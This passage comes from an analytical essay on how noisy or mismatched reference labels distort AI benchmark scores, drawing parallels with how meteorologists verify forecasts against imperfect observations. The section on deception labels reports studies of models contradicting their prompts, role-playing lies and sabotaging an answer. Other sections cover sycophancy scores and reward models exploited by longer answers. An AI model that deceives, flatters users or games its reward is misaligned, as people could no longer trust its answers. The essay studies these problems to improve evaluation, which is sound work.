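where y is the box's average in millimeters per day. When the box averages 10 mm, the standard deviation is 6.3 mm. When it averages 1 mm, more than a quarter of gauges record no rain at all (own calculation from the fitted distribution).

One remedy is to average the observations over each of the model's grid boxes. This takes several gauges per box, and even five give only an estimate of the average. A gridded analysis, which blends observations with a model, fills the gaps but adds that model's errors. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, recommend that benchmarks for AI weather models include actual observations as well as analyses, though they warn that interpreting observations takes expertise.

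The other remedy is to adjust the forecast to the gauge's scale. Forecasters often run an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same day whose spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues replaced each forecast in the ensemble with a random draw from the distribution of gauge readings for that amount of rain. A forecast of 10 mm might become 4 mm or 17 mm. The altered ensemble predicts what a gauge will record, so scoring it against gauge readings is fair.

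Suppose a model correctly predicts that a box will average 2 mm of rain, so it gives a 100% chance of at least 1 mm. Only about 48% of gauges in such a box record that much. Scored against gauges, the perfect forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.52, worse than always saying 50%. Spreading the forecast to account for variation among gauges changes it to 48% and improves the score to 0.25 (own calculation).

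The effect on real forecasts was smaller but still large. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues tested the method on summer 2018 forecasts for Europe from a 50-member ensemble at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For forecasts one day ahead, the Brier score for at least 1 mm of rain improved by up to 22%. The continuous ranked probability score, which extends average absolute error to forecasts of a whole distribution, improved by 12%. The model was unchanged, so these gains came entirely from making the forecasts and observations comparable. The gains shrank at longer range, where the model's own errors dominate, and after day 7 the change in the continuous score was no longer statistically significant.

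Forecasts that gave a high probability of at least 20 mm were still unreliable after the correction, which points to real problems in the model. The size of the correction is also uncertain. With a lower estimate of the mismatch, based on radar and a finer model, the 12% fell to 9%. A later memorandum from the same center, *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020), extends the approach to temperature and wind.

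Ignoring the mismatch can also favor the wrong forecast. An ensemble that is too spread out for box averages may happen to match the scatter of the gauge readings and look better calibrated than one with the right spread.

### One stored answer for many acceptable ones

Suppose a medical benchmark asks for a symptom of carbon monoxide poisoning, and the reference answer is "headache". That is correct, but so is "dizziness", which scores 0 if the evaluator requires a match. If a system gives an acceptable answer on a share a of the questions, and a share c of those answers match the stored one, its measured accuracy is

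m = a × c

A system with 95% acceptable answers, 70% of which match the key, scores 66.5%. A system with only 85% acceptable answers, 85% of which match, scores 72.3% and ranks first (own calculation). The key contains no wrong answers, so auditors who check only for those would find nothing to correct.

Meteorologists have a similar problem with thunderstorms. A forecast model may predict isolated storms slightly out of place, and strict scoring counts each one as both a miss and a false alarm. CAWCR's guide describes "fuzzy" verification methods, some of which count a near match as a hit. An AI judge that accepts any reasonable answer works similarly. According to the guide, every fuzzy method assumes something about what makes a forecast good. An AI judge's instructions also contain an assumption about what makes an answer good.

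Multiple-choice tests avoid the matching problem by limiting the answers a system can give. But chatbot users rarely offer a list of options, so the test may measure a different behavior from the one that matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared the two formats on 220 items. Five models from February 2026 answered each item with and without the options, both directly and through a setup that combined several answers, for a total of 4,400 responses.

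| Test | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Facts about AI (control) | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions, control) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

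*Share of safe or correct responses in the tests of Gringras; differences are in percentage points.*

A test's answer options may leave out the response a model would otherwise have given. For example, a model that must choose between two political opinions can't reply that reasonable people disagree. Gringras also notes that the open-ended format doesn't show the model the sycophantic answer, which it might otherwise choose.

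However, the scoring changed along with the format. A program compared multiple-choice answers with a key, while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could account for some of the difference. In an earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras argued that the two controls made this explanation hard to defend, because a lenient judge should have raised the control scores too. The paper withdraws that argument. The judge used different instructions for each test, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on exam questions. With only ten items, the control on AI facts is also compatible with anything from a 16-point fall to a 15-point rise. In the exam control, three of the 50 questions referred to options that the model couldn't see. Without those questions, the multiple-choice advantage for direct answers falls from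 8.8 points to 6.0.

The forum post gave a multiple-choice score of 83.0% for bias, but the October 2026 version of the paper gives 94.3%. The open-ended score is still 99.2%. The 11.3-point revision is more than twice the remaining gap between the two formats. The sycophancy figures are the same in both versions, so they are better evidence that format matters, although people still need to check the judge's grades.

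Format affected some models much more than others. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% with answer options to 75.0% without them, while GPT-5.2 rose from 57.1% to 60.0%. Gringras concludes that changing the format can reorder the models. But Opus already led GPT-5.2 by 49.0% to 42.5% on the 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions in the main part of the study. The reversal may therefore be due as much to the choice of 70 items for the format comparison as to the format itself.

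A test can also change format without the evaluator noticing. Gringras tried a setup in which one call to a model splits up the question, several "worker" calls answer the parts, and a final call picks an option. Scores on four safety tests fell by an average of 7.3 points. In a sample of 150 questions, half had visible options, but only 8 of 423 worker prompts contained any. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call had to fit their answers to the list. When Gringras gave the workers the options on 200 bias and truthfulness items, Llama 4 recovered none of the loss, but four other models recovered between 40% and 91%, so the missing options probably caused much of their apparent loss of safety.

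In a smaller test with commercial agent software, the program that loaded the bias questions left out the answer options, so no model chose "unknown", the unbiased answer when a passage doesn't settle the question. This looked like a large increase in bias until Gringras read the prompts.

### A narrow pool for a wider population

If a safety label is meant to represent public opinion but the people who supply it all come from one group, their average judgment represents only that group's opinion.

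*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images. The researchers recruited similar numbers of raters for 30 groups, one for each combination of gender (two categories), generation (three) and ethnicity (five). Each rater judged about 50 images, and the raters in each group together covered the whole set. The researchers can therefore compare how, for instance, young Black women and older South Asian men rated the same images.

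Equal groups are useful for comparisons, but they don't make the overall average representative. Each ethnicity gets a fifth of the weight, whatever its share of the people who use the system. To estimate what users think, an evaluator has to weight each group by its share of users:

p = Σ w × r

Here w is a group's share of users, r is the share of that group who would call the response harmful, and the sum runs over all groups.

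Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of younger and older users, and 70% of the younger users but only 20% of the older ones would call a response harmful. Across all users the figure is 45%, so the majority label should be "harmless". If 80% of the raters are young, the expected figure rises to 60% and the label becomes "harmful". Giving the two age groups equal weight restores the 45% (own calculation). This weighting works only if the raters in each group resemble the users in that group, which is doubtful when all the raters come from one online platform. If the pool has no older raters, weighting cannot correct the label.

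Groups may also differ in how they use a rating scale. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) compares how demographic groups' scores vary with content severity, using ratings of AI-generated images and of the comments in the Toxicity dataset. If one group gives a 3 wherever another gives a 2, a cutoff at 3 produces very different rates of harm for the two groups. If one group barely distinguishes mild from severe content, replacing that group with another could change which system looks safer.

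### A false statement for an intention to deceive

Some labels, such as those in tests for deception, record something visible in place of something nobody can observe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Raters can see whether a statement is false, but not whether the model was trying to mislead anyone.

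MASK, a benchmark of AI honesty, includes prompts that give a model a fact and then a reason to deny it. In one, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it snapped to attention and held the President's gaze, then promised that everything was secure. MASK counts this as dishonest because it contradicts the fact in the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt the model was deceiving anyone, since the stage directions suggest it was writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They concede that the question itself may have made the model suspicious.

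A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another AI model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. If the model has accepted the new identity, "I am Qwen" is false but honest. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A label based only on whether the statement is false would be "dishonest" in both cases.

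In an early version of another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong answer is labeled "deceptive", although Gemma concealed little because it immediately disclosed the sabotage. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while following the instruction to give a letter, though Smith and colleagues also consider that it meant to deceive and was bad at it.

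Even a genuine attempt to mislead may not involve any thought about the listener. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting similarly to the name. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a guess about what an opponent will believe, and Smith and colleagues want detectors to catch this kind of deception.

These labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose a test labels 100 transcripts "deceptive", but 60 of them are role-play with no intent to deceive. A detector that recognized real intent perfectly would flag only the other 40, so its measured sensitivity would be 40%. A detector that checked only whether the model had contradicted its prompt could flag all 100 (own calculation).

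Evaluators could instead use a model's written reasoning, which sometimes includes a plan to deceive. That gives much clearer positive examples, but it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A detector could then get a perfect score by searching the text for plans. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might also work on real deception, but confirming this would require the examples that are missing.

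### Why more labels don't help

Suppose an evaluator averages n independent labels. If each has random variance σ², and b is the difference between what the labels measure on average and what the evaluator wants to know, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

More labels shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. In the example with two age groups, b is 15 percentage points, and most users would say "harmless". Yet the majority label is "harmful" about 75% of the time with 11 raters from the unbalanced pool, and about 98% of the time with 101 (own calculation).

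Kappa measures agreement between raters, so it can't detect this error or any other mistake they share. Raters would agree almost perfectly that Gemini's reply to the President contradicts its prompt. A preference label can be just as repeatable when neither response is really better. Reducing the error requires a different measurement.

| Reference | Repeating the measurement | Changing the measurement |
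|---|---|---|
| One rain gauge | Read the same gauge again | Average gauges from across the box |
| One stored answer | Ask another expert whether it is correct | Ask experts which other answers are acceptable |
| A narrow pool of raters | Hire more people from the same pool | Recruit the missing groups and weight them |
| A false statement | Ask more raters whether it is false | Change what the listener knows and see whether the model changes its behavior |

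The last remedy, suggested by Smith and colleagues, is to test models in closely related scenarios. If a model lies only when the listener cannot check, that is evidence that it takes the listener's beliefs into account. This evidence is weaker than what several extra measurements would provide, because the new scenario may also change what the model believes about its own situation.

### Where the comparison with rainfall weakens

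The average rainfall in a box is a definite quantity, and with enough gauges meteorologists could measure it as closely as they liked. The set of acceptable answers isn't definite until somebody defines it. Experts asked to list every acceptable reply to a grieving user would disagree about where the list should end, and collecting more lists wouldn't settle it. For rater pools, the population average is well defined only after the evaluator has decided whose opinion counts: current users, everyone the system might affect, or the citizens of one country. Deception may be harder still. Smith and colleagues argue that a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that for current models there may be no fact about what they are.

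In the fitted equations, the mean gauge reading is also almost exactly the box average, so the errors largely cancel over many days and forecasters mainly need to allow for the scatter. Errors in AI references, however, tend to bias results in one direction. When a single stored answer is correct, requiring a match with it can only lower a system's score, and labeling role-play as deception can only raise the measured rate of deception. Adding random noise to a system's answers, as forecasters do with an ensemble, wouldn't correct either bias.

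In AI tests, the size of the error can depend on which model is being tested, whereas the difference between a gauge reading and the value for its grid box doesn't depend on which model made the forecast. Removing the answer options raised Opus's sycophancy score far more than GPT-5.2's, so no single adjustment could convert both models' multiple-choice scores into open-ended ones.

An evaluator who can't measure the intended property can still make a narrower claim. For example, raters can check whether a model contradicted a fact in its instructions in 30% of scenarios, but not whether it is deceptive 30% of the time. Smith and colleagues consider a similar narrowing, from detecting deception to detecting statements that the model knows to be false. They think this is promising but warn that the problem remains, because somebody still has to establish what the model knows.

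## Noisy preferences in reward-model benchmarks

Preference labels record which of two responses raters like better, and raters can observe this directly. The labels are still noisy, because people disagree about close calls and because many benchmarks replace human choices with rules meant to pick the better response.

A reward model gives every response a number, its reward. As Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, developers usually train it on the assumption that a rater's chance of preferring response A to response B depends on the gap between their rewards:

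P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two responses' rewards to calculate the chance that a person prefers the one with the higher reward. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3. Training adjusts the rewards so that these chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The usual benchmark score is pairwise accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%. In RewardBench 2, the preferred response has to beat three others, so guessing scores 25%. A pair counts the same whether the preferred response's reward is higher by 0.01 or by 5. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't reflect whether raters found a response "slightly" or "significantly" better, which some datasets record.

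### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose that two raters label the same pairs and agree on 73% of them. If each independently picks the majority choice with probability p, they agree when both pick it or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84. In a benchmark with one label per pair, the label then matches the majority choice 84% of the time, and the other 16% of labels may be honest minority choices. A reward model that always picks the majority choice has an expected accuracy of 84%, and no model can have a higher expected accuracy without information about the individual raters.

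The calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult, which the Bradley–Terry model itself contradicts.

| Reward gap | Raters who choose the better response | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

*Own calculation from the Bradley–Terry formula.*

A benchmark with equal numbers of these three kinds of pair would have an agreement rate of 71%, and the formula would give a ceiling of 83%. The true ceiling is 80%, the average of the middle column.

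The formula always errs in this direction. If d = 2p − 1 is the majority's lead on a pair, the agreement rate is (1 + the average of d²)/2 and the ceiling is (1 + the average of d)/2. Because d lies between 0 and 1, the average of d is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of the average of d². So 73% agreement is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%. The ceiling is 73% if raters always agree on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest (own calculation).

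Disagreement among raters also shrinks measured improvements below the ceiling, most of all on close pairs. Where raters split 60 to 40, a reward model that goes from picking the majority choice 70% of the time to 90% gains only 4 points of measured accuracy (own calculation).

The accuracy ceiling is low for some real data, such as HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences from Anthropic. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the original raters. In Wu's own experiment, 50 participants agreed with the labels only 56.1% of the time. If both sides are equally reliable, these figures imply ceilings of at most 75% and 67% (own calculation). A score of 85% on such labels would be suspect, because the model might have seen the labels in training or learned the tastes of a few prolific raters.

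### Finding wrong labels from the pattern of answers

Many reward-model benchmarks take their labels from unit tests, older answer keys or errors inserted on purpose, rather than from single human choices, so a perfect reward model could score 100% if the labels were right. Land and Bikel's audit covers four such benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench) and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

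The method comes from educational testing, where a question that the best students miss more often than the weakest usually has something wrong with it. For each item, Land and Bikel fit a curve for the chance that a model of ability θ matches the label:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. The floor c is the chance that a very weak model matches the label, and the ceiling d is the chance that a very strong one does.

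Of the 20,986 items, they removed 1,822 on which the models' answers were tied, invalid or unanimous, which left 19,164. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items whose results were in line with the models' overall performance. Then they held the abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with d = 1, which assumes that very strong models always match the label, and once with d = 0, which assumes that they always contradict it. An item is suspicious if the d = 0 curve fits better, as it did for 874 items, or about 5%.

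Estimating the ceiling d directly works less well, because the fit can converge to the wrong curve. One mislabeled item in RewardBench 2 got an estimated ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly odd, even though stronger models were more likely to contradict its label.

| Method of ranking suspicious items | Wrong labels in the top 100 | Wrong labels in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ceilings of 0 and 1 | 98% | 95% |
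| Lowest estimated ceiling | 95% | 87% |
| Classifier trained on the curves' parameters | 93% | 90% |
| Disagreement among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| Disagreement among all models | 80% | 73.5% |

*Results from Land and Bikel, leaving out items with no clear answer.*

Using only the ten strongest models works nearly as well as the full method in the top 200, so most of the information comes from what strong models reject. The full method also needs a large panel. Its precision in the top 100 fell to 90% with 29 models instead of 114, and to 71% with seven.

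Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no clear answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. But the unflagged group is much larger, so it contains roughly 550 problem items, compared with about 700 in the flagged group (own calculation). Reviewing only the flagged items would remove the worst errors but leave over 40% of the problem items in place.

Some of the most obvious labeling errors were among the items removed before the detector ran. Every generative model in the panel had contradicted the label on 27 of those items. Land and Bikel reviewed these 27 by hand and classed 22 as mislabeled and five as matters of taste. In one, the user asks how to make escargot, and the response labeled better is a one-sentence summary, while the one labeled worse is a full recipe.

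GPT-5.4, which supplied the check labels after reading up to three models' arguments for each side, was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, but that doesn't rule out a bias it shares with the others. Such a bias could matter for the hard chat items in RM-Bench, which pair a terse correct response with a detailed flawed one to catch models that favor style over accuracy. If the whole panel has this weakness, its strong models will contradict a correct label together, and GPT-5.4 may agree with them. Land and Bikel read every item above a stricter cutoff themselves, except the expert science questions in GPQA Diamond, so this is less of a concern for the most suspicious items than for the many less suspicious ones.

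A hard question with a tempting wrong answer can produce the same pattern as a wrong label, because weak models guess while strong models all choose that answer. Land and Bikel assumed that the labels in GPQA Diamond were correct, since non-experts can't check them, and the detector still flagged six of its 165 questions. A flag is therefore a reason to review an item, but doesn't by itself justify changing the label.

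### Where the wrong labels came from

Flag rates varied enormously with the way the benchmark's makers had produced the labels.

| Part of the benchmark | Origin of the label | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard chat | Makers inserted errors into the rejected response and shortened the preferred one | 32% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | A program checked whether the response obeyed a constraint | 21% |
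| JudgeBench, knowledge | Answer key of an earlier benchmark | 14% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | Unit tests and step-by-step labels for mathematics | under 1% |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | Original answers to school mathematics problems | under 1% |

*Selected results from Land and Bikel.*

Mechanical labeling rules were the most common cause of noisy preferences. For example, one RM-Bench prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The preferred response restates the task in one sentence and contains no code, while the rejected one contains a working program. The rule marked the shortened response as preferred because it had no inserted error.

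Other errors came from older datasets. JudgeBench includes a calculus problem about a hawk that drops its prey. The correct answer is 209.1 meters, but MMLU-Pro, an earlier benchmark, turned the problem into a multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 as correct, and JudgeBench copied the mistake. Its preferred response gives 198.7 and its rejected response gives 202.7, so both are wrong.

The remaining items have no single best answer. In one multiple-choice question, two options give the same coordinates and differ only by a space in the code that displays them. Such pairs do little harm in training data, where errors average out over many examples, but in a benchmark each one arbitrarily adds or removes a point.

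### Agreement with wrong labels as a warning sign

Wrong labels can also help reveal a reward model that scores well for the wrong reasons. On a pair with a wrong label, a perfect reward model would never agree with the label, and a coin flip would agree half the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agrees 78% of the time, which is suspiciously high. Its peers agree 38% of the time, partly because the detector selects labels that strong models disagree with. But the same selection applied to all six reward models in the panel, so it can't explain why this model's agreement is so much higher.

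The anomaly appeared only on preference benchmarks. No reward model agreed unusually often with wrong labels on the multiple-choice questions. This fits both suspected causes, contamination (the training data contained test items) and over-optimization (developers chose data or model versions that raised the benchmark score). Land and Bikel couldn't check for contamination because Skywork has released training data only for an earlier generation of its models. They add that a model might share a benchmark's labeling patterns for another reason, such as having learned to prefer the response that follows an instruction exactly.

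An evaluator could help separate these explanations by building new test pairs with the same rules. A model would keep its advantage on the new pairs if it had learned the rules, but lose it if it had memorized the old items.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Benchmark accuracy is also a weak indicator of errors in a reward model's training data. Wu trained two small models on HH-RLHF after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the reward-model preferences flipped on 11% of pairs. If those flips account for the change in accuracy, about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so their effects on accuracy nearly cancelled out (own calculation). Some of these flips would probably have occurred between two training runs on clean data.

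Noise in the test labels may have made the damage look smaller than it was. If the labels are as unreliable as 63% agreement suggests, and all pairs are equally difficult, a measured fall of 0.9 points corresponds to a fall of about 1.8 points when measured against the majority choice (own calculation).

The average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses fell much faster than accuracy. It halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Wu treats this as the loss of half the reward signal, but smaller gaps aren't necessarily harmful, since halving every reward wouldn't change which response ranks higher. Under the Bradley–Terry model, swapping 16% of labels at random reduces a true gap of 2 to about 1.1, and the better response still scores higher (own calculation).

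Wu tested the practical effect with best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates N responses and the reward model picks one. Each corrupted reward model chose from up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and the model trained on unaltered labels graded the choices. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption rose and disappeared at 50% corruption, although the corrupted model's own rewards kept rising with N. An accuracy check would have caught the failure at 50%, because accuracy had fallen to chance. Intermediate levels of corruption are more worrying, because selection loses some of its value while accuracy barely falls.

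Which labels are wrong also matters. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The first result overstates the harm from ordinary errors on close pairs, because swapping every close pair teaches a model the reverse of what people prefer, whereas raters who can't decide should get only about half of them wrong.

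Raters are poor at noticing such mistakes. In 200 trials, Wu's participants chose a response and then had to justify their choice on a page that presented the other response as the one they had chosen. They missed the swap 91% of the time. This suggests that asking raters to explain their labels is a weak check, though the experiment doesn't show how often labels get swapped in practice.

Wrong labels in real training data are hard to count. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions, on five public datasets.

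| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

*Estimates from Pan and colleagues.*

The two highest figures probably overstate the error rates. Pan and colleagues model each response separately instead of in pairs, so their method may count it as noise when a mediocre response is better in one pair and worse in another. As a rough comparison, the 63% agreement between researchers and raters on HH-RLHF implies that about 25% of labels differ from the majority choice if both groups are equally reliable, and 37% if the researchers are always right (own calculation).

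Low figures can also be misleading, because a tool that learns from the labels can learn a systematic mistake in them. UltraFeedback had a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months after its release, until somebody inspected the data by hand. According to Wu, correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Twenty-eight labels that reversed a comparison

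A comparison of two AI judges shows that a few wrong labels can change a result. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a much cheaper commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. One of their tests was HaluEval, in which a judge decides whether the evidence supports an answer. On a subset of 240 answers, they replaced 28 labels after a human check and left both judges' outputs unchanged.

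| Labels | Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | JEV | **87.5%** | **0.176** | **0.413** | **0.070** |
| Original | GPT-6 | 86.7% | 0.245 | 0.524 | 0.123 |
| Corrected | JEV | 95.8% | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| Corrected | GPT-6 | **98.3%** | **0.032** | **0.070** | **0.010** |

*Results from Li and colleagues, with the better judge in bold. Lower is better in the last three columns. The Brier score runs from 0 to 2 here, and log loss is the average of −log of the probability given to the recorded label.*

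With the original labels, JEV looked better on all three probability scores and slightly more accurate. After the correction, GPT-6 led on everything.

Only four of the 28 corrected labels affected which judge was more accurate. Both judges had given the same verdict on the other 24, so correcting those labels raised both scores equally. Correcting the four turned JEV's lead of two answers into a deficit of six (own calculation).

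The 24 shared verdicts do affect the probability scores, because a wrong label penalizes a confident judge more than a less confident one. If the judge is right and the label is wrong, a probability of 99% adds 1.96 to the total Brier score, while 80% adds 1.28 (own calculation). On the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 was at least 90% confident in 96% of its verdicts and JEV in 83%, so wrong labels would tend to penalize GPT-6 more. Checking only the items on which two systems disagree is therefore enough to determine which is more accurate, but not which gives better probabilities.

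The correction is itself selective. A team member who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts checked the 36 answers on which at least one judge had contradicted the label, plus six others as a control. An AI model gave a second opinion, and another team member settled the three cases where the model and the first checker disagreed. Nobody checked the remaining 198 answers, on which both judges agreed with the label. All six control labels were correct, but six are too few to rule out even an error rate of 30%. About 18 wrong labels among those 198 would be enough to put JEV back in front on the Brier score if GPT-6 were on average 10 percentage points more confident than JEV on them (own calculation). Li and colleagues therefore call the result a sensitivity analysis and don't treat the corrected labels as the truth.

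The same check on two preference benchmarks left GPT-6 ahead, with its lead growing from 1.3 to 3.0 points on 400 pairs from RewardBench and from 14.6 to 16.0 points on 350 pairs from JudgeBench. Preference labels are harder to correct. The human and AI checkers had a kappa of 0.81 on the HaluEval answers, where the evidence settles most questions, but only 0.29 on RewardBench. On the 14 RewardBench pairs where both judges disagreed with the label, the final human verdict supported the label four times, the judges five times and neither five times.

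### Does a higher score produce a better model?

A reward model's benchmark score is useful mainly if it predicts how well models trained with that reward model turn out, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it often doesn't.

Scores don't carry over reliably between benchmarks. In tests by Li and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B beat GPT-6 on RewardBench by 94.0% to 92.5%. On JudgeBench, where the judge usually has to work out which answer is correct, it scored 71.1% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%.

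The most direct test of training outcomes is *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), which used 13 reward models to train each of four small language models, with three runs per combination. The rank correlation between a reward model's pairwise accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 for all four language models and sometimes negative.

Noisy labels can't explain this result. Shang and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the truth, both to label the pairs and to grade the trained models, so the labels matched the goal exactly. Accuracy was still a poor guide. ArmoRM is an imperfect substitute for human preferences, but the pattern was similar when a different reward model served as the truth and when a GPT model judged the final outputs.

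One reason is that training and selection favor the responses with the highest rewards, while a benchmark weights all its pairs equally. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly except for 1% of responses, which are bad but get an extremely high reward. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one of these responses, so the model's accuracy is at least 98%. But if the model is used to select the best of 64 responses, it will pick a bad one 47% of the time (own calculation).

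Conversely, some errors do no harm, because a wrong reward hardly affects training if the language model almost never gives the response in question. Shang and colleagues show that an error can even help. In one of their simulations, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training on the true rewards moved almost all the probability to it and then stalled. Training on rewards that wrongly gave it −1 moved the probability directly to the best response.

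They used this analysis to design a more lenient accuracy measure. It does not count an error if the reward model scores the rejected response below the average for the language model's own outputs, since training is unlikely to make such a response more common. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

Other work suggests the same conclusion, but with less data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, compared three benchmarks' rankings with results after best-of-N selection and after training. The rank correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.37, and the paper's own benchmark did best. These values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models the difference between 0.03 and 0.37 could easily be chance (own calculation).

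*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is somewhat more favorable to benchmarks. It trained the same language model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall. But a higher score didn't guarantee a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. How easily the language model could exploit the reward model mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the language model tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one.

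*R-Align* (2026) reports the sharpest contrast, though for only one pair of reward models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well on the standard benchmarks, and each was then used to train the same language model under the same conditions. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the failure.

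## How meteorologists score forecasts against imperfect observations

Meteorologists can't remeasure yesterday's wind the way auditors of reward-model benchmarks can recheck a doubtful label, so they have developed ways to correct the forecast's score instead of the observation.

### What noisy observations do to good forecasts

Suppose a forecaster knows for certain that a tornado will hit a district, and is always right about this, but spotters report only 90% of tornadoes (q1 = 0.9). If the forecaster states a probability f, the expected Brier score against the reports is

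0.9(1 − f)² + 0.1f² = 0.09 + (f − 0.9)²

As with the rain gauge that missed one rainy day in ten, the honest forecast scores worse. When a tornado is certain, a forecast of 100% gets an average Brier score of 0.10, while a false 90% gets 0.09 (own calculation; lower is better). The logarithmic score, or log loss, is harsher because it gives the honest forecaster an infinite penalty the first time a tornado goes unreported.

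Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, points out this bias toward forecasting the reports and also notes that scores change with the quality of the observations, which can hide real changes in the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's yes/no forecasts go from 10% wrong to 14% wrong while the share of wrong reports falls from 10% to 5%. The measured error rate falls from 18% to 17.6%, so the forecaster appears to have improved slightly despite becoming much worse (own calculation).

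Noisy observations also distort the rank histogram, the standard check on an ensemble's spread. Meteorologists sort the ensemble's members from lowest to highest and note where the observation falls among them. With 50 members there are 51 possible places, and if the ensemble has the right spread, each is equally likely, so a chart of how often the observation lands in each place should be flat.

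*Effects of observation errors*, published by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, tested how noisy observations affect forecast evaluation. It simulated a simple chaotic system with an idealized 50-member ensemble, then added random noise to the true outcome. When the noisy observations were ranked against the ensemble members, they piled up at both ends of the histogram. Forecasters can easily mistake this U shape for a sign that the ensemble is too narrow. Reliability diagrams, which compare stated probabilities with how often the events occur, were much less sensitive to the noise.

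In an example from Bessac and Naveau, the truth has a variance of 2 and the observations have a variance of 3. The truth would fall outside the range of a perfect 50-member ensemble 3.9% of the time, but the observations would fall outside it 8.4% of the time (own calculation). A forecaster who widened the ensemble in response would make it worse.

### Subtracting the observation error

The simplest correction applies to squared error. Let f be the forecast, t the truth and o the observation. Since f − o = (f − t) − (o − t), squaring and averaging gives

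mean (f − o)² = mean (f − t)² + mean (o − t)² − 2 × mean (f − t)(o − t)

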